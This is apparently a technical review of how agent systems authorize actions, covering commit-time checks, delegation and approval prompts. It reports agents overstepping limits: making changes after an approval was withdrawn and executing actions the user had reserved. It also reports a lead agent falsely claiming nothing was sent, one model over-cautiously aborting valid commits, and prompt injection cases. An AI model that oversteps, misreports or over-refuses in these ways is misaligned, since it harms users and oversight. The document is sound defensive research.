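Fatmi argues that coordination frameworks can't authorize agents' actions, writing that "Coordination is not authorization". These frameworks produce plans, but an agent can then retry a failed step or call a tool outside the plan without further approval. If the coordinating software fails, agents may continue with an outdated plan. Because no check has to approve each action as it happens, even a well-ordered plan doesn't guarantee what the agents will do.

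This conclusion follows partly from how Fatmi defines the frameworks. His formal model assumes that orchestration software never evaluates individual calls, which implies that it can't authorize them. A framework that puts a blocking check before every call doesn't fit the model. But Fatmi accepts such checks elsewhere in the paper, where he allows Faramesh to run as a library inside the agent's runtime and orchestration frameworks to embed an equivalent hook. Surapani and colleagues list a guard in the orchestration runtime among their six placements and rate its visibility into multi-step work as moderate to strong.

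Planning an action and authorizing it are separate jobs. When the model picks a booking agent and plans a payment, it is only proposing those actions, however sensible the plan. Code in the same program can decide whether to authorize them, provided that the model can't alter that code and every call goes through it.

Fatmi's objection to orchestrators also applies to Faramesh, which fails if an action can run without it. One of his stated assumptions is that the executors, the components that carry out actions, obey Faramesh. For his tests, he built executors that required a signed permit, and none of 10,000 direct calls or 10,000 calls through a different software library succeeded without one. These results show that the permit check works, but they don't establish that real tools can't be called without a permit.

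Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, defining coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit. By that definition, seven actions in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit, which conflicts with the absence of successful bypasses. He attributes the shortfall from 1 to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced, so he may also have counted rejected attempts.

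Signed permits also don't help with a hostile recipient. The booking agent will take a card number with or without a permit, so the user's own network client has to be the executor that enforces permits on outgoing messages. A stronger idea, from Fatmi's implementation notes, is to release credentials only after a permit is issued and only for the approved action. The same approach would work for the payment card. The model could write a placeholder in its message, and the runtime would insert the real number only after the authorizer allowed that message. A message that bypassed the check would then contain only the placeholder.

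### Treating a message as an action

An MCP call gives the authorizer a tool name and typed arguments, but an A2A message has no field that names the skill or operation the sender wants. According to AGNTCY, the message's fields cover identifiers, the sender's role, the content, metadata, extensions and references to related tasks. The receiving agent infers the skill or operation from the content, which may be ordinary prose.

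The sender's authorizer has to decide before the receiver interprets the message, and it has to treat sending as an action even when the text only asks a question, because the message discloses whatever it contains. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that books a vacation. To find free dates, the assistant reads the user's whole calendar, including medical appointments. It also gives a booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. The paper proposes adding a consent field to messages or tasks and requiring the agent to get the user's approval for a stated type of data, purpose and recipient. In the revised example, the assistant asks to share only the available dates.

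The proposal dates from May 2025, before version 1.0 of A2A, and the message fields that AGNTCY lists do not include consent. A sender can apply the rule without a consent field. Enforcing the rule through such a field would work poorly, since the model that writes the message could also fill in the consent. The authorizer should build its own record from four properties.

| Property | Where the authorizer gets it | What it can catch |
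|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Address of the pending connection, matched to the operator's record | A message diverted to another server |
| Data classes | Labels on stored values, plus a scan of the text and attachments | A passport number in a fare request |
| Purpose | The task the user started and the grants for it | Card details sent before the user has chosen a fare |
| Size | Length of the message and a running total for the recipient | A whole calendar sent to arrange two dates |

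Data classes are the hardest of these to determine. The runtime can recognize a stored card number exactly and catch most passport numbers by their format, but it has no such way to recognize a sentence that mentions the user's illness. Lee and Lee found the same limit. Their tool-call constraint protected every field named in the agreement, but values outside those fields got through in 7 of 7 cases. For stronger protection, a policy can restrict the form of the message. The runtime could, for example, assemble fare requests from a route and two dates, without letting the model write any free text.

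An authorizer can easily get the purpose of an action wrong if it relies on the model, which will readily generate one. Fatmi argues that no check on the final action can recover the intention behind it, since different intentions can lead to identical actions. The authorizer should therefore take the purpose from the task that the user started. It can then check whether this kind of data belongs in this kind of task, which is a narrower question than why the model is sending it.

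A size limit is crude, but the check can apply it without interpreting the text. The check should refuse or question a 40-kilobyte fare request, whatever it contains. The limit should also cover the running total, because an agent could otherwise send the calendar one week at a time.

The record has to cover the whole message, including any files, structured data and extension data in the metadata. A check that reads only the visible text would miss them.

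### What A2A contributes to the decision

Version 1.0 of A2A has several authorization features, and each is easy to mistake for permission from the user.

An Agent Card can list security requirements for each skill, such as the OAuth scopes a caller needs to use it. AGNTCY classifies this feature as purely declarative. It can help a careful client request a narrow token for searching fares instead of a broad one that also covers payments. But a message doesn't identify the skill it invokes, so nothing transmitted ties a request to a particular skill's requirements.

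Extensions let agents add features to the protocol. An agent names an extension in its card, the client activates it with a header, and the extension's data travels in the metadata. AGNTCY quotes A2A's guide as saying that an extension "MUST NOT provide a way to bypass the agent's primary security controls". The guide also tells developers to treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. A client should apply this rule to protect itself. If the booking agent offered an extension for "pre-approved payment", the orchestrator could use the extension's message format, but the authorizer would still need a grant from the user.

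The third feature is `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, the state in which a remote agent pauses a task to ask for authorization. A client working for another agent can pause its own task in the same way. A2A does not define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY quotes a working draft of the specification under which an agent must not treat the change of state as authorization for any operation. The draft also forbids assuming that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task, unless the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension specifies that it does.

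The remote agent decides when to pause for input and writes the message explaining why, so the request is a claim. The booking agent might pause and report that the airline needs a passport scan before it can issue the ticket. That could be true, but the pause shows only that the agent has asked. If the orchestrator replies with the scan, that reply is a new outgoing message and needs its own authorization decision.

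A reply with no personal data can matter just as much. If the agent asks for approval to buy a non-refundable ticket, replying "approved" may commit the user to a purchase on terms that only the agent has described. The authorizer should treat this reply as a purchase, and the runtime should add the terms to it, such as "one ticket on the chosen flight for no more than $412." A dishonest seller could ignore those terms, but the user would have a record of what they approved, and the payment limit would still apply.

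### AGNTCY's task-based access control

AGNTCY has built part of a working system around these features. Its task-based access control lets an administrator attach a policy to a calling agent. Each rule lists tools by their actual names, such as `gmail_find_email`, and either allows or denies them. A rule can also require approval, in which case the system stops the call, sends a notification to a registered device and waits a short time for a person to answer. The system evaluates the policy at every call, so a change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire.

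AGNTCY illustrates the full design with an example in which an engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout is slow and fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator passes the work to a specialist agent, which reads logs and monitoring data through an MCP server that checks the policy each time. The specialist concludes that the payments service needs a restart, but the rule for the restart tool requires approval. The specialist pauses its task, the orchestrator pauses its own, and the engineer sees the proposed restart together with the original objective. After the engineer approves, an issuer creates an authorization for that one restart, and the MCP server checks the authorization and rechecks the policy before acting.

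The checks at the MCP server and AGNTCY's approval rule work today, but AGNTCY has not yet connected the rule to A2A's pause, and nobody has settled the format of the authorization that should come back. The message from the orchestrator to the specialist is also unchecked, because it doesn't name an operation that a rule could match.

To fill that last gap, AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The specialist could then refuse work outside its policy on arrival, before any tool call. AGNTCY requires that a declaration only narrow what the sender could already do, because otherwise a sender could gain authority by declaring it. If the specialist infers from the text that the work goes beyond the declaration, it must refuse or pause the task.

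This would work well between agents in one company, where the specialist has good reason to enforce the policy. It would do less for the flight booking, because an agent that doesn't support the extension ignores it, and a dishonest seller could accept a declaration that covers only a fare quote and then use the data for other purposes. The sender's runtime could still check each message against its declaration before sending it and refuse, for example, a message that declares a fare search but contains a card number. Because the declaration would come from the model, the runtime could treat it only as a reason to refuse a message.

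As AGNTCY describes the approval rule, the notification shows the caller, the agent or server it is calling, and the tool. That may be enough for an engineer deciding whether to restart a service. The limitation matters more for payments, because a user who sees only that the orchestrator wants to use the booking agent's payment tool can't tell whether the fare is $412 or $4,120.

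## Binding permission to the exact action

When a user approves an action, the software has to decide which request the approval covers and for how long. This can fail in two ways. The approval may never have covered the action that runs, or it may no longer be valid when the action takes effect, because the user withdrew it, it expired, or a fact it relied on changed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found both failures among 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all of these flaws. In 12 advisories, the approval didn't cover what the product executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts it depended on had changed.

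| Product | Approved | Executed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | One exact command | The same program with other arguments | Never covered |
| OpenClaw | A file transfer | The transfer on a different machine | Never covered |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The newest version on a branch of the same name | Never covered |
| OpenClaw | Running a script | The script after somebody rewrote it | Outlived a change |
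| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action after the operator tightened the policy | Outlived a change |

The advisories show that these failures occur but not how often, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. None of the five cases of outdated approval is a simple revocation. Santos-Grueiro cites a separate revocation flaw in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software. Jenkins could rerun a script after an administrator had revoked the script's approval.

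Widely used agent frameworks allow the same error. LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands development kit both run a call once someone has approved it, without rereading the approval or any outside facts.

Checking that a resource is unchanged doesn't detect whether permission has been revoked. Suppose an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes the release's only approval. The files and their destination haven't changed, so the check passes and the service publishes the release without approval.

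### Five parts of one justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization. The commit point is the last moment when the system can still stop an action from taking effect. At that point, the system must have at least one complete and current justification for the exact action. The table lists the parts of a justification, with values for the $412 payment to the booking agent.

| Part | What must be true | Value for the payment |
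|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission from the right party names this action | The user approved this seller, up to $450 |
| Premises | The outside facts behind the permission still hold | The seller is still in the accreditation register |
| Dependencies | The steps that had to come first have finished | The user's bank has completed its identity check |
| Binding | The request about to go out is the one the grant covers | Same address, amount and message contents |
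| Eligibility | This route of execution may still act | The user hasn't cancelled the booking task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other parts apply only if the policy names them, so a policy that omits the accreditation register gives no protection when the seller is no longer listed there.

The binding covers the facts that the request states, such as the recipient and the amount. Premises are facts that the approver relied on but the request doesn't contain, such as the contents of an approved script.

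A broad approval like "up to $450" can still meet the requirement for an exact action. The software derives a permission for the specific $412 payment from the recorded limit. The record has to cover every part of the request that matters. One of the OpenClaw flaws arose because choosing "Allow Always" for a command recorded the program but not its arguments.

All the parts must come from the same justification. Let *J* range over the available justifications. Commit-time authorization requires that

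there is a *J* such that every required part of *J* is valid now.

A careless check tests something weaker, that

for every required part, there is some *J* in which that part is valid now.

The second statement can be true when the first is false.

### How two approvals add up to a permission nobody gave

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the gap with a support ticket. Approval 3 is granted for a change while the ticket is at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, approval 4 is granted for the same change at that version and later revoked, but approval 3 is never revoked.

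| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version when given | 7 | 8 |
| Is the grant live? | Yes | No |
| Does the version match the current ticket? | No | Yes |
| Is the justification complete? | No | No |

Now an agent requests the change. A check that examines each part separately looks for a live grant and finds approval 3, then looks for a premise that matches the current ticket and finds the one from approval 4. Both records are genuine and current, so the check allows the change, even though the only person who approved it at version 8 has withdrawn that approval. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling.

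The same thing could happen in the flight booking. The user approves a refundable fare, the seller replaces it with a non-refundable one, and the user approves that too but then withdraws the second approval. If the first approval is still on file, a faulty check could combine it with the record of the newer fare and allow payment for a ticket the user has refused.

To prevent pooling, each signed record identifies the justification it belongs to, and the check rejects any combination of records from different justifications. The check must also take the ticket version from the approval record. If the software fills in the current version instead, it can make an approval of version 3, for example, look like an approval of version 8.

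Under this rule, an outdated approval doesn't always block an action. If nobody had revoked approval 4, its own justification would be complete, and the change could go ahead even though approval 3 was stale. Likewise, if two people have each approved a payment and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough when the policy requires only one.

Evidence pooling appears in none of the 17 advisories, so it has less support from practice than the other failures. Santos-Grueiro built cases to test it. With LangChain, his check refused a pooled request, but the same code without the naming rule applied it.

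### Making the last check part of the action

In CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, trusted code collects a signed record of each fact from whoever is responsible for that fact. The agent can pass along a justification's identifier but can't write or alter the records it contains. CommitGate looks for one complete justification and hands the request to the service that makes the change. That service checks again and makes the change in one indivisible operation, for example while holding a database lock, so that no withdrawal can occur between the two.

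One experiment shows why the second check is necessary. Santos-Grueiro kept approvals and tickets in separate services, had five models prepare the same change, and then altered only the approval. Over 300 runs, each combination of defence and case gave the same result every time.

| Defence | Approval ended before the check | Approval ended after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
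| Check the ticket's version | Applied | Applied |
| Client reads both services again | Refused | Applied |
| Separate recheck before the write | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Every defence allowed the change when the approval was intact or a fresh one had replaced it.

The last row uses a reservation because one lock can't cover two services. The reservation is a single-use permission for the exact change. The approval service issues it with a short expiry, and the ticket service uses it up in the same operation as the write. If somebody withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation still works until it expires. In a scripted test, a reservation issued at tick 10 stayed valid through tick 12 even though the approval was withdrawn at tick 11. For withdrawal to take effect immediately, the approval service would have to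 be able to cancel reservations, or both services would have to carry out the write together.

A message to a remote agent has an earlier commit point than a database change. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee excludes information the system has already disclosed, because no later check can bring it back. For the booking agent, the commit point is therefore when the user's runtime releases the message to the network. If the user withdraws permission a second later, the runtime can block the next message, but the seller already has the card number. Paying through the user's bank would add a later commit point, because the bank could still refuse the charge.

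### What models do when an approval disappears

To test whether a capable model would notice a withdrawn approval and stop, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local services. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it. The model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

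The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized change when no check protected the service.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

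Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused many of its runs as possible cyberattacks, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

The first column overstates the models' carelessness, because they had no way to detect some of the withdrawals. But they could have found 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools. Qwen still went ahead in 11 of those 14 cases, Gemma in 13, GPT in 8 and Sonnet in 9. Fable's provider answered only 11 of the 14, and Fable went ahead in 6 of them.

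Notices worked well for three of the models, but Qwen often acted too early to benefit from them. In 12 of its 15 failures, it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

Models can also be too cautious. In a simpler study, they saw a record with the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort. GPT committed only 4 of 215 invalid records, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was that it needed to check again, which the study didn't allow. Qwen committed 207 of the invalid records.

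An agent can get a full task score even when it acts without permission. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorized change in all 12 of their unprotected runs, and the benchmark gave each run full marks because it checks only the final database.

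### What the check stopped, and what it cost

The most realistic test used OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. Each model fixed a real historical bug in a Python library, ran the tests and tried to publish the result. While the agent worked, the release service silently revoked permission to publish to production. When only the files were checked, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made all 12 production writes despite the revocation. With CommitGate, none of these writes went through, while all 12 writes with a valid approval did.

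The 12 unauthorized writes are unsurprising because nothing in that set-up checked the approval. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published to a staging site instead, which they had separate permission to use and which the release instructions named as the fallback. In the other run, the agent stopped. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs and mostly failed for other reasons, so their runs provide little evidence about how agents recover from a refusal.

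The LangChain framework shows the current state when the model requests a change, waits for approval, and then runs the call without checking the state again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during the wait. In 23 runs across five models, LangChain applied all 28 resulting writes without authority, and his adapter refused all 28 in the matching protected cases. A better model would not have changed that result, because the model had no turn between the change in facts and the write.

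Another LangChain failure occurred without any outside change. All five models grouped two writes into one message after somebody had approved both at version 7 of the ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain made the second write anyway, but the protected version blocked it.

CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step compared with a simpler authorizer that makes the same checks, so this overhead doesn't include the time for the checks themselves. The whole path, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. An operator can get the same protection without CommitGate. In 96 scripted runs on three systems, services that made all the checks themselves refused the same 12 unauthorized changes as CommitGate. A plain recheck of the resource let nine of them through.

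Refusing legitimate work may do more than delay it. When 16 workers tried to change the same record with approvals for the same version, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again. Some models also lost valid writes because somebody had edited a field unrelated to the approved change. Tying each approval only to the facts it depends on avoided such refusals in all nine harmless cases Santos-Grueiro tested, but somebody has to work out which facts those are.

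### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved the main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In his model, every change has a complete justification at the instant it takes effect. The proof assumes that every change passes through the protected service, that the check and the change happen as one indivisible step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. To rule out pooling, it also assumes that the issuer of the records is honest, never reuses an identifier, and states the version that was current at the time of approval. The guarantee for reservations requires clocks that agree within a known margin.

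The proofs cover the model, not the Python code. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that neither of his prototypes for separate services meets the honest-issuing condition, so the pooling result doesn't apply to them.

Honest issuing also rules out the remote agent as a source of evidence. Suppose a payment depends on the premise that the fare terms haven't changed, and the runtime asks the seller's server whether they have. A dishonest seller would say no even if they had, so under the narrowing-only rule the server's answer could stop the payment but couldn't help justify it.

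### One approval, one payment

A current approval for the exact action can still lead to two payments. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms a $500 transfer once. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new single-use token for the same confirmation, and the user pays twice, even though each token worked only once, as designed. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

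Agents often propose an equivalent action again when the result of the first is uncertain. Xu and colleagues ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and gave them an uncertain result each time. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs.

| Uncertain result | Runs in which the agent proposed the action again |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
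| Ambiguous reply | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

Retrying is often right because the first attempt may have failed, so the system has to make retries harmless instead of forbidding them.

The researchers' design, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of what the user authorized, separate from any token. The record identifies the action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. For a single payment, it works as follows:

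1. The system issues a permission. If the agent asks again for the same action under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record back.
2. Before sending the payment, the system marks the permission as prepared and creates a key for it. If several processes try this at once, only one succeeds.
3. The system sends the payment with the key. If no reply comes, it sends the same payment with the same key.
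4. When a receipt with that key arrives, the system marks the permission as committed.

The user can revoke the permission until step 2. After that, the system has to assume that the payment may have gone out.

The third step needs an idempotent payment service, meaning one where repeating a request with the same key has no further effect. Without one, CapLease still limits how many payments it starts, but a crash at the wrong moment can produce a duplicate, as Xu and colleagues confirmed in a control test. An honest bank can meet this requirement, but the unknown booking agent might ignore the key and charge the card again. The user's side should therefore send the payment through a service it trusts, or ask the user before any retry.

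Ordinary single-use tokens didn't stop repeated requests, because each request got a fresh token. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, which decide whether an action is allowed, also let every repeated request through, because they don't count uses. CapLease blocked every repeated request and allowed every legitimate first action. It produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted processes, as long as the receiving service was idempotent. Its three stages took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

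An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did equally well. The protection comes from recording what the user authorized, and a new token format doesn't add to it.

The system also has to recognize that two differently worded requests are the same action. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it missed in a test set from 13.9% to 0.9%. Mistakes in the trusted records were far more harmful. When the researchers marked tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action. An MCP server's author can set this same read-only label.

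### Permissions whose basis has changed

A permission can also become outdated even if the approval, the policy and the agent have not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes ACCA, a design that ties an agent's permissions to the evidence that justified them. For example, a company might let an agent trade on its own because tests showed it works in calm markets. If the market turns volatile, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply.

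ACCA works out the agent's current limits from the evidence that still applies, and never exceeds a ceiling set by the user or company. Whenever the limits change, it increments a counter called the authority epoch. Suppose the system authorizes an order in epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the market changes, the trading limit falls and the counter moves to 42. The component that sends orders rejects this one because its epoch is out of date, and the agent has to request authorization again under the new limits.

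Commit-time authorization could handle the same case by listing market conditions as a premise of each order. With an epoch, one change invalidates every pending permission, including those that relied on the outdated evidence without listing it. But ACCA keeps a single counter for all of an agent's limits, so if the operator lowers the booking orchestrator's spending limit, pending fare searches also need new authorization.

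The evidence comes from a few scripted scenarios in a prototype for share trading. In one, when the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's tests, the agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it lost permission to make live trades on its own, and the epoch went from 1 to 2. When the market returned to normal, the permission was restored under epoch 3. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch. In another scenario, after the epoch changed from 1 to 2, the gateway refused an order authorized under epoch 1, and the simulated broker never received it.

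These tests show that the mechanism works as designed in one program. They used no real broker or queue, and they didn't test a change that arrives after the gateway's final check. An outside broker that doesn't check the epoch can still accept an order after such a change. The design also depends on the system detecting that conditions have changed and on someone having recorded which evidence depends on those conditions.

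### What an approval prompt must show

All these mechanisms enforce whatever a person approved, including anything they approved by mistake. *Approval Laundering* (2026) states that a human approval protects anything only if the operation the person reviewed is the one that runs. This requires a prompt that describes the real action and a record that ties the person's answer to that action.

Many approval prompts describe less than the exact action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 systems and found that most ask about single commands or calls, as Claude Code does before each shell command. Others, including LangChain's interrupt function, attach approval to the tool rather than the literal command. Two of the 17 advisories, one for Cursor and one for OpenClaw, concern prompts that left out some of a command's arguments. The vendors fixed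 both by showing the arguments in full.

A detailed approval prompt can also mislead if its wording comes from a remote agent or tool. Suppose the booking agent calls a $412 charge a "refundable deposit" and the model repeats the phrase when it asks for approval. The user then decides based on the seller's description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests for this weakness with a simulated approver that relies on the agent's text whenever the prompt shows any. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, found that what an approval screen shows can differ from what the model received.

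The runtime should therefore write the prompt from the pending action and from records that the remote agent can't change.

| Line in the prompt | Source |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Address of the pending connection, matched to the operator's record |
| Amount, and every other value to be sent | The request that the runtime will send |
| Kinds of personal data | The runtime's labels and its scan of the message |
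| What the user asked for | The user's own words, as stored |
| What has already happened in this task | The runtime's log of calls, messages and payments |
| How long the approval lasts and how many uses it allows | The grant that a yes would create |
| What the seller says about the fare | The seller's message, marked as an unverified claim |

The last line has to stay in some form, because only the seller can state its refund terms. Marking it as a claim and keeping it separate from the rest lets the user consider it without mistaking it for something the runtime has checked.

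The log of earlier steps matters because an action can look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains injected instructions, and later asks for permission to send a report to the auditor. The recipient is right and the user was expecting a report, so a prompt that shows only this action gives no reason to refuse, even though the earlier steps make it forbidden.

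The paper proposes a prompt that shows the combined effect of those steps and compares it with the user's original instructions. The prompt is built from a trusted record of tool events and each file's origin, never from the agent's own account. The reviewer gets no more information than a full log would contain, but in a form a busy person can use. The paper warns that one risk of such a summary is that a person who relies on it may miss whatever it leaves out, so the full request should stay one click away.

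When the user approves a request, the runtime should store the approval with a hash of the exact request, the facts the user relied on, an expiry time and the number of uses. If the user edits the amount, the runtime should store the edited request. If the seller raises the fare to $430 while the prompt is still on the screen, a click on "approve" covers only the $412 the user saw.

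## Carrying the user's permission through delegation

An orchestrator often splits a task among sub-agents, each of which handles one part. In the flight booking, one sub-agent might search for fares and another buy the ticket. The user spoke only to the orchestrator, so a limit such as "don't pay until I've seen the fare" has to reach the purchasing sub-agent indirectly. The authorizer also has to decide whether to allow a payment proposed by an agent the user never dealt with.

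### How a sub-agent gets the goal without the limits

A handoff is usually a message that one model writes for another. The message nearly always includes the goal, because the sub-agent can't start work without it. The limits on the user's permission are easier to omit, because the sub-agent can start without them and nothing fails immediately.

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind CapLease, traces such a loss in a simulated clinic. A school wanted a child's immunization record, and the user told the agents to prepare it for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The lead agent repeated that restriction to both supervisors below it. One supervisor then forwarded an empty message to a worker, which inferred the goal from its subtask and sent the record. A second worker under the same supervisor also got an empty message and sent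 the record again. In the other branch, where the restriction arrived, the agents stopped at the draft and asked the user. The lead agent finally reported, incorrectly, that nothing had been sent.

Even a careful summary can also omit the user's limits. In another trace, a doctor wanted a consultation note drafted for signature before it went back to the referring physician. In its first handoff, of about 1,700 characters, the lead agent asked for the note to be marked for signature but did not tell anyone to hold it back. After further empty handoffs, three workers each sent the note to the referring physician, published it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system.

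In July 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. They treat this as authority lost in delegation. But OpenAI's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, is that the model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to overwrite a directory variable and wiped the home directory by mistake. A sub-agent that had received the user's limits word for word could have made the same error. A check that allowed deletions only inside the project directory would have protected the home directory under either explanation.

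### Why a message can't create permission

Handoffs can add permissions the user never gave, as well as lose restrictions. Suppose the fare-search sub-agent tells the purchasing sub-agent that the user has approved the $412 fare. That may be true, or the fare-search sub-agent may have misread "prepare the booking" or repeated a line from the seller. The authorizer can't tell from the message alone. It has to check the trusted state for a grant that covers the payment, and ask the user or refuse if there is none.

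Xu and colleagues state the rule that delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user has given, but may not create it, widen it or activate it early. They also list things that agents can mistake for approval, such as finished preparatory work, a role that normally includes the next step, or agreement among the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that an upstream agent's output is not proof of authorization. It calls for a new check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

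A remote agent's statement deserves no more weight. The booking agent might write that the user has already confirmed the payment on its website. This could be true, but the seller gains if the orchestrator believes it. Metadata independence covers this case if *m* also includes messages from other agents. A message that the user has cancelled could still be a reason to stop and ask under a narrowing-only rule.

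Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two graphs of a multi-agent system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other where content came from. A handoff message belongs in the second graph. It can accompany a transfer of authority, but the authorizer needs a trusted record of that transfer.

### What MasDrift measured

The MasDrift benchmark measures how often agents exceed the user's permission when nobody is attacking them. Its 600 tasks come from eight areas of office work, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks the agents to prepare something and reserves certain actions, 3.2 on average, for later approval. The agents have tools for both the preparation and the reserved actions, so an agent that can draft a payment batch can also pay it. The benchmark uses fixed rules to count a violation when a reserved action takes effect in the simulated workspace.

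Xu and colleagues ran the tasks under nine coordination conditions. Depending on the condition, one agent worked alone, two to eight peers handed work to one another, or a tree of supervisors divided it among workers. Two of the conditions repeated a peer network and a tree but gave the agents specialized roles. Five of the six model configurations used one model throughout, and in the sixth GPT-5.6 Sol led a team of GPT-5.4 Nano agents. The table averages the results of the five single-model configurations with no defence in place.

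| Condition | Agents | Tasks with a reserved action executed | Tasks with all required steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Peers | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Peers, specialized | 4 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| Peers | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One-level hierarchy | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Two-level hierarchy, specialized | 7 | 12.6% | 97.9% |
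| Three-level hierarchy | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Across all the hierarchies, agents executed reserved actions in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% in peer networks. Hierarchies also finished more of the work, which is why people use them. The third level wasn't worth adding, since it raised completion by less than half a point and violations by 8.1 points.

Eight peers did no worse than two, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference. The number of tool calls doesn't fully explain it either. A three-level hierarchy made about 69 calls per task and a single agent made about 6, but reserved actions were also a larger share of the hierarchy's calls, at roughly 1.1% compared with 0.07% for the single agent.

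Xu and colleagues blame the layer between the user and the agents that hold the tools, where instructions are restated. Their data support this for only some of the models. They had an LLM judge whether the user's main restriction had been weakened or dropped in each run before an agent acted. With Qwen3.7 Plus in the three-level hierarchy, agents executed reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or dropped restriction in only 1.3%. In at least 32% of tasks, agents therefore broke a restriction that the judge considered intact. When the researchers checked the judge against human labels, it had missed about one in six weakened or dropped restrictions, far too few to explain the gap.

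The prompts may have contributed. Supervisors had instructions to finish only after using the tools or deciding they were irrelevant, and workers had instructions to use all the relevant tools. The single agent's prompt instead made it responsible for staying within what the user had asked for. A fairer comparison would have given every agent that same reminder.

Sol shows the opposite pattern from Qwen. All-Sol teams lost the restriction in 44.7% of multi-agent runs but executed reserved actions in only 0.6%. When Sol led Nano agents, it lost the restriction about as often, but the violation rate in hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% in Nano-only hierarchies. A company that tested Sol alone and then gave it cheaper workers would underestimate the violation rate.

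However, the evidence on Sol is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports 90,000 runs, with all 600 tasks in every condition, but Sol's token totals and its count of lost restrictions both match what 200 tasks per condition would produce.

Some sub-agents therefore never received the limit, and others apparently received it and acted anyway. Better handoff messages would help only the first group, but a check outside the agents can stop both groups.

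### Looking up the permission or passing it on

Xu and colleagues built two such checks. Both start with a policy that a separate model, the compiler, writes from the user's request. The policy has one rule for each tool. Each rule gives the scope in which agents may use the tool and a stage, which indicates whether the request permits the action now, only after approval, or never.

In the first design, source lookup, the system stores this policy outside the team of agents. Every call goes back to it, however many handoffs came before. In the second, chain carrying, each handoff passes on a copy of the policy that the sender may narrow but not widen. If *P*₀ is the original policy and *P*ₖ is the copy after *k* handoffs, the chain requires

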